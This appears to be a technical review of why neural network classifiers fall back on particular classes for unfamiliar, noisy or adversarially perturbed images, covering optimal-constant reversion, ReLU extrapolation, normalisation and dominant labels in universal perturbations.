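The product of weights and activations is the signal that carries information about the image. Suppose two ReLU units have bias terms of 0.3 and 0.1. If a cat photograph produces signals of 4 and −3, the units output 4.3 and 0. If a dog photograph produces −2 and 5, they output 0 and 5.1. The next layer can easily separate these outputs. If both signals are a hundred times weaker, the outputs are 0.34 and 0.07 for the cat, and 0.28 and 0.15 for the dog. Both pairs are close to 0.3 and 0.1, the layer's output with no signal, so the later layers produce nearly identical logits for the two images.

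Kang and colleagues made three measurements to test whether this happens in trained networks. They used a four-layer network on rotated MNIST digits and a ResNet20 on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

They first compared the squared length of the product of weights and activations between distorted and ordinary images. In the later layers, this length fell steadily as rotation or noise increased. The drop was larger the more layers the signal had passed through.

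Next, Kang and colleagues looked for a reason in the direction of the activations. A weight matrix amplifies some directions strongly and others hardly at all, and training images produce activations that lie mostly along the strongly amplified ones. The researchers calculated the share of an activation vector's squared length that lies along these directions, and found that this share fell as the distortion increased. Suppose, for example, that a layer has 500 inputs and its matrix amplifies only 50 directions. A vector pointing in a random direction would have about 10% of its squared length along those 50, so the layer would pass on about a third of its length. Three such losses in a row would leave about 3%. Activations from distorted photographs don't point in random directions, but the same kind of loss can build up more gradually.

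For the third measurement, they set the signal at one of the last layers to zero and ran the rest of the network. The output is then the accumulated constants, which are the combined effect of that layer's bias terms and everything fixed in the layers after it. These constants were close to the OCS in both a cross-entropy model and a squared-error model.

The same pattern appeared in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions.

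Kang and colleagues found similar trends in otherwise identical networks trained without normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation. They used a small network for MNIST and AlexNet for CIFAR-10. Normalisation layers might have been expected to interfere, since layer normalisation can restore a weak signal to its usual size if there are no constants to swamp it. After training, batch normalisation uses a stored average and spread instead of recomputing them, so these values are constants too.

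These measurements show that signals shrink and predictions revert to the OCS in the same networks. One stronger test of whether the shrinking causes the reversion would be to scale a noisy image's activations back to their normal length and check whether the prediction moves away from the OCS.

### Why training could produce this

Kang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the shrinkage, which covers two-class ReLU networks without bias terms.

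If a network fits its training images with a margin γ, its final output for each of them has a size of at least γ. If the layers after layer j can lengthen a vector by at most a factor C, the activations at layer j must have a length of at least γ ÷ C. The activations for training images therefore cannot be tiny, and with enough training data the same holds on average for new images from the same source.

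The other half of the argument is that activations for unfamiliar images can easily become tiny. Among solutions that fit the data, gradient descent tends towards those with small weights. In deep and wide networks, this pushes each weight matrix towards rank one, where it passes on only the part of its input that lies along a single direction. An unfamiliar image whose activations are nearly perpendicular to that direction in any one layer would lose most of its signal there.

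The theorem is weaker than this description. Its upper bound on the final output has one term for the overlap with the important direction and another that depends on depth. The depth term approaches one instead of zero as the number of layers grows, so the bound allows a sizeable output even with no overlap. The layer measurements are better evidence for the shrinkage than the proof is.

### Where the constants come from

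It is less obvious why the constants should end up near the OCS. The network always receives an image during training, so nothing forces the constants to be a good answer by themselves.

The early stages of training suggest an explanation. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks learn to give the average answer for every input before they learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for networks without activation functions under certain conditions on the data, and observed it in convolutional networks trained on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces. Human volunteers who spent three days learning which plants grow on which planets showed a similar bias early on.

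Every training picture changes the bias terms, while only some affect any particular detail of the weights. If 90% of the labels are "cat", most pictures raise the bias term for "cat", and these changes add up. Changes to the weights that respond to ears or fur depend on the picture and partly cancel. The output layer's bias terms have the most immediate effect, because those of earlier layers act through later weights, which are small at the start of training.

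The early phase doesn't strictly require bias terms, however. Rubruck and colleagues also found it in convolutional networks without them. Training pictures have a lot in common, and a network can use the shared part as if it were a constant. The early phase disappeared when the researchers placed each class of digits in a separate area of a larger picture, so that the classes no longer shared any pixels.

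A bias term contributes the same amount whatever the input is, but in the linear networks that Rubruck and colleagues analysed, the part learned from shared content is proportional to the input's overlap with the average training picture. For an unfamiliar image with no such overlap, this part would contribute nothing. A network without bias terms might therefore learn the OCS early in training but still not output it for images of static.

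Rubruck and colleagues didn't follow the constants to the end of training or test the networks on OOD images. Their work gives a plausible origin for the constants, but later training could still change them.

### The bias term and the hardest training points

Kang and colleagues have a separate result about the end of training. It applies to a network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, ReLU units, no bias terms except a single constant b added to the final output, and the exponential loss:

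loss = exp(−label × (f + b))

Here f is the network's output before the constant is added. The part of the network that computes f has to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by some factor multiplies f by a fixed power of that factor. The result also assumes that gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps and that the weights and b settle into fixed proportions as they grow.

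Late in training, the loss depends almost entirely on the training points with the smallest margin, where the margin is label × f. A point with a margin of 5 has about 148 times the loss of a point with a margin of 10. The points with the smallest margin of all are called margin points, and they play the same role as support vectors in older classifiers. Each one pushes b in the direction of its own label. Kang and colleagues conclude that

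b is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points

Suppose there are ten margin points, seven positive and three negative. The sum is 7 − 3 = 4, so b is positive and an input with no signal gets the positive label. With five of each, the sum is zero and b favours neither class.

The short proof treats the loss as equal at all margin points. With margins defined by f alone, this is exactly true only when b is zero. Once b is positive, the negative margin points have a higher loss and push back harder. If all ten margins stay equal and fixed while b changes, b comes to rest where

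7 × exp(−b) = 3 × exp(b)

which gives b = ½ ln(7/3), or about 0.42. This happens to be exactly the OCS of the exponential loss for data with 70% positive labels. The direction is the same as in the original result, so this problem affects the size of b more than the class it favours.

Only the margin points affect b, and their labels need not have the same proportions as the whole training set. If the training set has 900 cats and 100 dogs, but the ten margin points are three cats and seven dogs, the OCS favours "cat" while b favours "dog". Kang and colleagues therefore say that b approximates the OCS if the labels of the margin points are distributed like those of the training data.

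The result does not cover ten classes, cross-entropy with several outputs, or networks with bias terms in every layer. If something similar holds in those settings, a network trained on a balanced dataset could still have unequal constants, because some classes have more hard pictures than others. This could give a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 a preferred class, but that is a conjecture.

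### Which class the constants favour

If the classes are unequal and the accumulated constants match the class frequencies in the training data, the fallback output clearly favours the most common class. After training on 90% cats, the constants favour "cat" by 2.2 logits, the log of the 9-to-1 class ratio, and a picture with almost no signal cannot overcome that.

When ten classes are equally common, the OCS assigns each a probability of 10%. A real network's constants are never exactly equal, however, and argmax picks the class with the largest output, however small its lead. The weaker the input signal, the more a small difference between the constants affects the prediction.

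Suppose the constants of a cat-dog network favour "cat" by 0.2 logits. Each image also shifts the lead of "cat" over "dog" by an amount that varies between images and averages zero. If these shifts follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how often the network predicts "cat".

| Typical size of the picture's contribution (standard deviation, in logits) | Share of "cat" | Median probability of the predicted class |
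|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 97% |
| 1 | 58% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 55% |

As the signal weakens, the network becomes less confident and its preference for "cat" becomes stronger. In the last row, its outputs diverge from the OCS by only about 0.005, yet it predicts "cat" for nearly every picture.

A weak signal has this effect only if the network has constants. Without them, making the last layer's features ten times smaller makes every logit ten times smaller and leaves their order unchanged.

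The constants also include more than the last layer's bias terms. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.5 when there is no signal, and its outgoing weights are 0.4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If the last-layer bias terms are −0.1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the constants add up to 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The network predicts "cat" even though "cat" has the smaller bias term. Dai's finding that "bird" did not have the largest last-layer bias therefore doesn't rule out this mechanism.

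Confidence is a rough test of whether small leftover constants decide the output, because they would give the top class a probability only slightly above 1/K for K classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class an average probability of 77% on noise. If the other nine classes share the remaining 23% equally, the top class's logit must exceed theirs by 3.4, which is far more than small constants would produce. Geirhos and colleagues' networks became more certain under the heaviest noise, which also doesn't fit this explanation. Either the constants in these networks were very unequal, or the noise still produced a substantial signal.

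Lee and Lee's noise predictions are also hard to explain with the OCS. If some of them came from the ordinary long-tailed network, either the signal from the noise must have been strong enough to affect the output, or the network's constants must have been far from the class marginal.

An easy, direct test of the prediction is to set the signal at a late layer of a trained ten-class network to zero, record which class the network predicts, and check whether it predicts the same class on noise. If the two predictions were unrelated and each was spread evenly over the classes, they would agree in about 10% of cases across many independently trained networks. Kang and colleagues plotted the accumulated constants, which are the right quantity for this test, but compared them with the OCS rather than with counts of predictions.

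### Inputs that do not weaken the signal

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which outputs moved away from the OCS.

One exception involved adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The test used MNIST digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits were further from the training data than the originals, but the network's outputs on them were also further from the OCS, and the activations were larger than normal in every layer. This makes sense because the method finds changes that the network responds to strongly.

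The other was the model that predicts age from a photograph of a face. Blurring the faces moved the outputs towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away. The activations in an inner layer shrank with blur and grew with impulse noise. The model also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues speculate that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, and so treated the speckles as a sign of old age.

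In both exceptions, the activations grew when the outputs moved away from the OCS, as we would expect from the mechanism. The exceptions also show that we can't predict from the OOD score alone whether a network will revert to the OCS, because an unfamiliar picture may contain more of what the network responds to than an ordinary one does.

Later studies of OOD detection disagree about how common shrinking signals are. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the average, spread and maximum of the activations are higher for familiar images than for OOD images in most feature dimensions. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features, so they could be plotted directly, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The features of these photographs clustered near the origin, where both features are zero.

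Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found more mixed results in ImageNet models. Photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs. Noise images and pictures of a single colour had shorter ones in most models. This was true for models with and without pretraining on larger datasets. Müller and Hein note that earlier claims about short feature vectors for out-of-distribution inputs were based mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time.

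A long feature vector does not necessarily produce large logits, because its direction matters too. A vector of length 12 with 30% of its length along the directions that the last layer amplifies contributes 3.6 along them, while a vector of length 10 with 80% contributes 8. Müller and Hein measured the features before they were multiplied by the weights, and Kang and colleagues measured them afterward, so both results could be right. Still, the fallback on constants looks more plausible for static and blank pictures than for photographs of unfamiliar objects.

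Reversion also has a limit. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that a ReLU network follows a single linear formula in each of its outermost regions, which extend without end. If an input moves far enough out in one of these regions, the outputs keep growing and the confidence can approach 100%. Kang and colleagues' theory avoids this case by considering only inputs up to a fixed magnitude. Image files have a limited range of pixel values, so an unfamiliar picture often differs from the training data more in its pattern than in its magnitude.

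### Choosing the fallback through the loss

If networks revert to the optimal constant solution (OCS), changing the loss should change the answer they fall back on. Kang and colleagues tested this by allowing a classifier to abstain, with a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

They trained one kind of model to predict the reward of every option with squared error, and had it choose the option with the highest prediction. Its OCS is the average reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class is right one time in ten, so the average reward is

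0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so a model that has fully reverted scores abstaining 3.5 points higher than choosing a class. Small differences between the constants are not enough to reverse that gap. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier, by contrast, is trained with the true class as the best action every time, so its OCS never favours abstaining.

When Kang and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 reward model pictures of cars with increasing noise, its predictions approached −3.5 for the classes and 0 for abstaining. They also measured the winning output directly by counting the model's choices, and found that it abstained more and more often. On four image datasets, the reward models and the ordinary classifiers received similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward models did better as the images became less familiar. The ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.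 A model that never abstains and has accuracy a receives an average reward of 5a − 4, which is negative when a is below 0.8.

The experiment is good evidence that the loss can determine the fallback. It is weaker evidence for complete reversion, because the model can start to abstain long before it reaches the OCS. If the model gives its most likely class a probability p, the expected reward for naming that class is 5p − 4, so the model should abstain when p drops below 80%, even if the picture still contains quite a lot of information.

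Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) later extended the idea to language models in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* and found a different kind of fallback. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D, and called a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were evenly distributed. In another, only the familiar questions had evenly distributed answers, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the predictions of the model trained on the first version moved towards an even split across the four letters, while those of the model trained on the second moved towards half B and half C.

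The model fell back on the answers to the training questions it had found difficult, not on the average of all the answers. The researchers suggest that pretraining is the reason. A network that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge to separate easy examples from hard ones, so its constant output reflects the whole training set.

A test with open-ended trivia questions supports their explanation. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, its rate of giving that reply no longer depended on familiarity.

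Rewards had a similar effect. A correct choice earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four answers earned −1.75 on average. Models that received −3 for abstaining guessed on unfamiliar questions, while those that received 0 abstained.

Many image classifiers also start from a pretrained network. If they behave the same way, their preferred class could depend on the labels of the training images that the pretrained network represented poorly, even when every class has the same number of images. A researcher could check this by making one class more common among those images, using easier images of the other classes to keep the class totals equal, and counting the predictions for each class on a probe set.

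## Strong input signals: the class with the steepest response wins

When an image leaves only a weak signal in the network, the constants can determine the prediction. With a strong signal they hardly matter, because a bias of 0.3 is small next to a signal of 40. The prediction then depends on how fast each logit grows with the signal, and the predicted class may differ from the one the constants favour.

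### Why noise can produce a strong signal

An unfamiliar image can produce large activations without unusually bright pixels. Many filters in the first layer of an image classifier detect edges, roughly by subtracting neighbouring pixels from each other. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If the pixel values have variance v and neighbours have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between two neighbours has variance

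2 × (1 − 0.95) × v = 0.1v

Pixels in static are independent, so the difference has variance 2v. The filter's output is therefore typically √20 (about 4.5) times as large on static as on the photograph, even if both have the same brightness and contrast.

Later layers may weaken this signal, as Kang and colleagues found for noisy CIFAR-10 images, or pass it on, as in their age model with impulse noise.

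### Following one image along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens when the signal grows without limit. A ReLU unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the whole network follows one linear formula:

logit of c = (slopes of c) · pixels + constant of c

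The slopes and the constant combine the weights and biases of all layers, and a different pattern of active units gives a different formula. The number of possible patterns is huge but finite. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

Now multiply all pixel values of an image by a factor α and let α grow. The image moves along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin, where every pixel value is zero. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot return to a region that it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must cross a last boundary and stay in one region from then on. In that region,

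logit of c = α × (slope of c along the ray) + constant of c

lead of c over d = α × (slope of c − slope of d) + (constant of c − constant of d)

As the input signal gets stronger, the constants stay the same while the slope terms grow, so the class with the largest slope eventually wins. If all the slopes are negative, this is the class whose logit falls most slowly. The winning class's lead keeps growing, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Raising the softmax temperature only postpones this, because it divides every slope by the same number.

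The result depends on several conditions:

- Every step from pixels to logits has to be piecewise linear. This is true of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU and leaky ReLU units, and max and average pooling.
- No two classes may have identical slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. It would fail if every unit in the last hidden layer were off along the ray, leaving the last layer's bias terms to decide at any distance.
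- The result holds for almost every direction, but two classes can tie for the largest slope in exceptional ones.
- The pixel values must be free to grow without limit, which they are not in an image file.

The theorem also applies to one direction at a time. It guarantees that some class wins with near certainty, but the winning class can differ between images. There is a preferred class only if the same class has the largest slope for most images in a probe set.

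### Slope against constant

Suppose that, for a certain noise pattern, two classes have the logits

A = 0.5α

B = 0.3α + 3

Class B has the larger constant, and class A has the steeper slope. The two logits are equal when 0.2α = 3, so they cross at α = 15.

| Signal size α | Logit of A | Logit of B | Prediction | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | B | 95% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | B | 88% |
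| 10 | 5 | 6 | B | 73% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | tie | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | A | 73% |
| 30 | 15 | 12 | A | 95% |
| 50 | 25 | 18 | A | 99.9% |

In general, the crossing point is the difference between the constants divided by the difference between the slopes. If A also had the larger constant, it would win at every signal size.

A network with these logits would classify a probe set with signal sizes between 12 and 14 entirely as B. Raising the contrast by 30% would move the sizes to between 15.6 and 18.2, and the network would then classify the same set entirely as A. The winner's predicted-class share would be 100% both times, though its softmax probability would never exceed 66%. In a real network the slopes also change whenever a unit switches, so the winner can change several times before the ray reaches its last region.

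Without bias terms or other constants, there is no crossing point, so changing α cannot change the prediction. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) tested this by training image classifiers with and without bias terms, which had similar accuracy on the original images. At lower contrast, the networks without bias terms kept their accuracy, while the ordinary networks generally lost some. The constants therefore affect predictions at low contrast, although accuracy doesn't show which classes gain from them.

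### Contrast, brightness and noise

The meaning of α depends on which image has the value zero. If black is zero, multiplying the pixel values raises both brightness and contrast. Many classifiers first subtract the average pixel value of the training images, so zero is a uniform grey and multiplication mainly changes the contrast.

Adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel has a more uniform effect. A ReLU network has finitely many slopes, so its logits have a maximum rate of change. The logits of two images can therefore differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the images, and brightening both equally doesn't change that distance. But the lead of the class that responds most steeply to brightness keeps growing, so with enough added brightness this class wins on every image. Adding enough of any other fixed pattern has the same effect if one class responds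 to it more steeply than the others.

The conclusion is less certain for noise of growing variance, because each noise image has its own direction. But many networks average each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer. Averaging over 64 independent positions makes the variation between noise images eight times smaller. Different noise images may then have nearly the same slopes, so the same class would win on almost all of them. This would fit the tight cluster of noise features that Lee and Lee saw, but it is an inference, not part of the theorem.

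Hein and colleagues tested the growth in confidence on networks for MNIST digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied images of uniform noise until the network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for MNIST, 28.1 for house numbers, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training a second set of networks to be unsure about noise raised the factor for CIFAR-10 to 45.3, but the network still became overconfident when the factor was large enough.

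Most of these enlarged images are not valid pictures, because their pixel values exceed the permitted range. When Hein and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 98% of the images a top probability above 95%. The ray argument doesn't explain this, because clipping takes the image off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of uniformly distributed pixel values to the maximum, so the result is mostly white. The experiment measured confidence, not which class won.

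Clipping also limits how strong the signal can get. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.25 in a typical photograph. The strongest possible noise sets half of the values to 0 and half to 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The contrast can therefore be at most twice that of the photograph. In the example with classes A and B, if doubling the contrast raises the signal from 10 to 20, the winner changes from B to A. But A's probability would be only 73%, far from the certainty the theorem predicts for an unlimited signal.

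Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that enlarged inputs are a poor model for unfamiliar pictures. They trained ResNet18 networks on five datasets of small images, tested each network on the other four and estimated why detection of the unfamiliar images fell short of a perfect AUROC. Inputs that reached regions of excessive confidence, together with overlap between the training classes, accounted for 4.2 percentage points of the shortfall. Unfamiliar images with the same features as familiar ones accounted for 7.4 points. Both losses almost disappeared in networks they had pretrained on ImageNet. Excessive confidence seems to be the smaller problem on ordinary unfamiliar pictures, although the AUROC does not measure which class wins.

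### What normalisation layers change

Confidence can approach 100% only if one logit's lead over all the others grows without limit. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation prevents this. It gives the activation vector of a 512-unit layer a length of about √512, or 22.6, before any learned rescaling, however strong the input, so later layers with fixed weights can produce only bounded logits. Batch normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because it uses stored averages.

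With layer normalisation, one class still wins as the input signal grows, but its lead stays bounded. Suppose the activations before normalisation are αu + c, where α is the signal strength, u comes from the image and c comes from the constants. As α grows, the normalised activations approach those for u alone. The logits therefore approach fixed values, and the class with the highest one wins at every sufficiently large α, perhaps with a probability of 60% instead of nearly 100%. Constants in earlier layers lose their influence, but bias terms after the normalisation still affect the logits.

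In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict a single number. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output over random starting weights grow without limit far from the data. Adding one layer of normalisation anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for any finite training set. They also fitted small networks to simple curves. Beyond the training points, the ordinary networks continued the local trend, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Because these networks have only one output, the results concern the size of the response, not the choice between classes.

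Rashid and colleagues also use a steep response deliberately. They add a class for unfamiliar inputs and make its logit depend on the squares of the features. If an ordinary logit grows as 5t and the extra one as 0.1t², the extra class wins once t exceeds 50. They prove that in a ReLU network, under mild conditions, this class eventually wins along almost every ray, so the class the network prefers on very distant inputs is the one for unfamiliar inputs.

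### Dominant labels

A fixed pattern too faint to see can also favour one class. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found, for each of six ImageNet networks, a single pattern that changed the network's predicted label for most photographs. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of about 250. The table gives the results for 50,000 validation photographs.

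| Network | Photographs whose label changed |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% |

For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the class that most of its images changed to after they added the pattern. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in a group pointed to the same label, which the researchers called a dominant label. Their method for finding the pattern did not target any particular label. They don't report how many photographs each dominant label received, so these labels' predicted-class shares are unknown.

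People can still recognise these photographs easily, so this case differs from static or heavy fog. The finding is still relevant because something all the inputs share overrides their differences.

*FG-UAP* (2022) counted the predictions for patterns made with its own method. A few classes received a very large share, whereas an even split would give each class 0.1%. The most frequent class was the one the network predicted for the pattern alone. Consistent with this, *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) found that the average logits on altered photographs were roughly proportional to those for the pattern alone. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020), the network's response to an altered photograph correlated strongly with its response to the pattern and only weakly with its response to the original photograph.

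The photograph still has some influence. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a study of the smaller photo collection VOC2012, again found dominant labels, but it also found strong links between related classes such as cat and dog. This may be why several labels dominate instead of one. A faint pattern adds to the logits of an animal picture without erasing them, so another animal is often the easiest class to reach.

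### Large regions or steep directions?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, the space of all possible pixel values. In uniform noise, each pixel is independent and equally likely to take any permitted value, so all possible images are equally likely. A class's predicted-class share on such noise therefore estimates the fraction of image space that its region fills. A researcher could compare these shares with the same network's dominant labels. However, most of image space looks like static, so a class could fill much of it without coming near any photograph.

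Their own measurements suggest that direction matters a great deal. On CaffeNet, the universal pattern changed 85% of labels, while random patterns of the same overall size changed only 10%. A random combination of 100 directions that often lead across nearby class boundaries changed 38%. The size of a region alone doesn't explain why only certain directions reach it so quickly. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reviews later explanations based on the curvature of the boundaries. These explanations also concern directions that many images share.

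Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, offer an explanation closer to the slope account. They found patterns that raise the score of one class on almost any image. With a mild diamond-shaped striping added, a CIFAR-10 network classified a deer as a frog, and it did the same with other images. The score was approximately a sum of two separate parts:

score of frog ≈ G(amount of striping) + H(rest of the image)

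G increased whether Jetley and colleagues added the striping or subtracted it. A linear classifier could not behave this way, because reversing the pattern would reverse its effect on every logit. The classifier predicts this class because the class's score rises with the pattern almost regardless of the image. But they found similar patterns for all the other classes, so this doesn't explain why only a few labels dominate.

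Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the question in a network that sorts short sound recordings into 12 classes, mostly spoken commands. They created ten universal perturbations and counted the labels that the network gave to the recordings it now misclassified. The most common label was "left" or "unknown" for nine of the perturbations, and "up" for the tenth, where it made up 92% of these labels. When they prevented the search for perturbations from aiming for "left", "unknown" was the most common nine times. When they excluded both "left" and "unknown", "up" was the most common seven times, "right" twice and "go" once.

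If region size alone determined the dominant class, the same class should dominate every time under the same restrictions. The results nearly match this prediction, though the search procedure may have influenced them. All ten perturbations came from one trained network, so they don't show whether retraining would change the dominant classes. Vadillo and colleagues propose that the network's greater sensitivity to certain features might explain the dominance. In that case, dominance would depend more on how steeply the network responds to those features than on the size of the class's region.

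### Telling a weak signal from a strong one

The two mechanisms make different predictions for the same probe set.

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the feature vector | Shorter than for ordinary photographs | As long or longer |
| What determines the class | The accumulated constants | The steepest response to the input |
| Confidence | Close to that of the constant output | High, unless normalisation limits it |
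| Lower contrast | Same class | The class may change |
| Higher contrast | The class may change | Same class |

The most useful measurement is therefore the length of the feature vector (the feature norm) on the same images for which the researcher counts predictions. Pearce and colleagues write the part of a logit that comes from the features as

(length of the class's weights) × (length of the features) × cos(angle between them)

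The feature length is the same for all classes, so it affects how much these products outweigh the last layer's bias terms but not which product is largest. In the trained networks that Pearce and colleagues examined, the bias terms were small and the weight vectors had similar lengths, so the class whose weight vector is closest in direction to the features should usually win. After training on long-tailed data, differences in weight length could matter too.

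Pearce and colleagues found that the feature vectors of unfamiliar images tended to be shorter than those of familiar images and less well aligned with any class. In Müller and Hein's ImageNet models, photographs of unfamiliar objects often had longer vectors. So a result from one network and probe set may not apply to another.

The constants can make the raw length misleading. With no signal, the features equal the constants from earlier layers, which may not be zero. If this constant vector has a length of 6 and the features for a noise image point in the same direction with a length of 7, the image has added only 1 to the length. The researcher should therefore subtract the zero-signal features before measuring the length. Repeating the count at half and double the contrast would then test whether the class changes as predicted in the table.

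The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average top probability of 82.5% on blurred noise within the permitted pixel range, compared with 94.9% on its test images. As with Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier, high confidence on noise points to a strong signal or very unequal constants. The MNIST network of Hein and colleagues averaged 46.3% on noise, which is closer to the even split of 10% and could come from a partly weakened signal.

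## Resemblance between the input and a class's training images

When the signal is strong, the classifier predicts the class whose score rises most steeply with it. Static may raise the score for "bird" or "cat" most steeply because it resembles that class's training images. Training teaches a network the patterns that tell its classes apart, and an unfamiliar image may contain more of one class's patterns than of any other's, even if people see no likeness.

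### Where out-of-sample images went

Dai asked directly which category a network predicts for images that belong to none of its categories. The cat-dog network gave these answers for noise and for the other eight classes of CIFAR-10:

| Images | Share classified as "cat" |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% |
| Ships | 93.1% |
| Planes | 91.9% |
| Frogs | 85.7% |
| Cars | 81.4% |
| Trucks | 73.8% |
| Birds | 70.1% |
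| Deer | 59.1% |
| Horses | 27.5% |

Horses and deer received the fewest "cat" answers, which resemblance explains well because they have long legs and muzzles, like many dogs. But resemblance is a poor explanation for the many "cat" answers given to ships, which don't look like cats. If the eight kinds of object appeared equally often, the network would label 73% of them "cat".

The plane-dog network is easier to explain. It classified 86.0% of trucks and most ships and cars as planes, which are also vehicles, and most horses as dogs, which also have four legs. Only the noise, nearly all of which it classified as "plane", doesn't obviously resemble either class.

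The features that make an input resemble a class depend on the classifier's other classes. Dai altered pictures step by step to raise the "dog" logit as far as possible. This filled the pictures with dog heads and faces in the cat-dog network, but produced whole dogs with bodies and legs in the plane-dog network. Dai's explanation is that cats and dogs have similar bodies, so only the head separates them, while every part of a dog differs from a plane. This fits the results for horses. A horse's body and legs are evidence for "dog" against "plane" but not against "cat", and the share of horses labelled "dog" was 13 points lower in the cat-dog network than in the plane-dog network.

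### The search for a cause in CIFAR-10

The ten-class network classified nearly all noise as "bird", although that class did not have the largest bias term in the last layer. Dai also found that the weighted sum of the features was not small for noise, but did not check how much of that sum came from constants in earlier layers.

Retrained networks and other architectures gave the same answer, so Dai looked for a cause in the dataset. One possible explanation was that bird pictures vary so much that they cover the part of image space where noise lies. Dai clustered the raw images to test this, but the birds did not stand out. Another possible explanation, which Dai did not test, was that birds often appear against noise-like backgrounds.

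A comparison of features gave a more positive result. Dai averaged the last convolutional layer's output over the images of each class, treated noise as an eleventh class, and measured

distance between two classes = ½ × (1 − cosine of the angle between their average features)

The class closest to noise was "bird". Among the ten real classes, "cat" was central, which might help explain why the cat-dog network classified so many unfamiliar objects as "cat".

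However, finding that noise has features close to those of "bird" is almost the same as finding that the network predicts "bird" for noise. Training tends to turn a class's weight vector towards the class's typical features, and the network usually predicts the class whose weight vector is closest in direction to the image's features. The result does make it less likely that the network predicts "bird" merely because that class has an unusually long weight vector, but it doesn't show what in the bird pictures made the network give noise such features.

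The preprint is short and has not been peer reviewed, and Dai concedes that it has no reasonable explanation for why noise should be labelled "bird". Menn and colleagues' "cat" results also count against its conclusion about the dataset. Still, the over-predicted classes in both studies were animals, as were "deer" and "frog" in Lee and Lee's experiment. Fur, feathers and foliage have more fine detail than the painted metal of a truck, so noise might resemble animal images in general. But six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so four different classes drawn at random would all be animals about 7% of the time. And if noise resembled fur, Dai's plane-dog network should have labelled it "dog".

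### Texture in ImageNet networks

The evidence for texture is better on ImageNet, where many classes consist of little besides texture. Menn and colleagues gave 1,000 Gaussian noise images to four trained ImageNet networks and counted the predictions for each class.

| Network | Most common prediction | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | Chain mail, 99.3% | Prayer rug, doormat, chain |
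| VGG16 | Doormat, 98.9% | Sandbar, dishrag |
| DenseNet121 | Prayer rug, 93.6% | Chain mail, nematode |
| ResNet50 | Window screen, 78.8% | Jean, tennis ball, armadillo, golf ball, goose |

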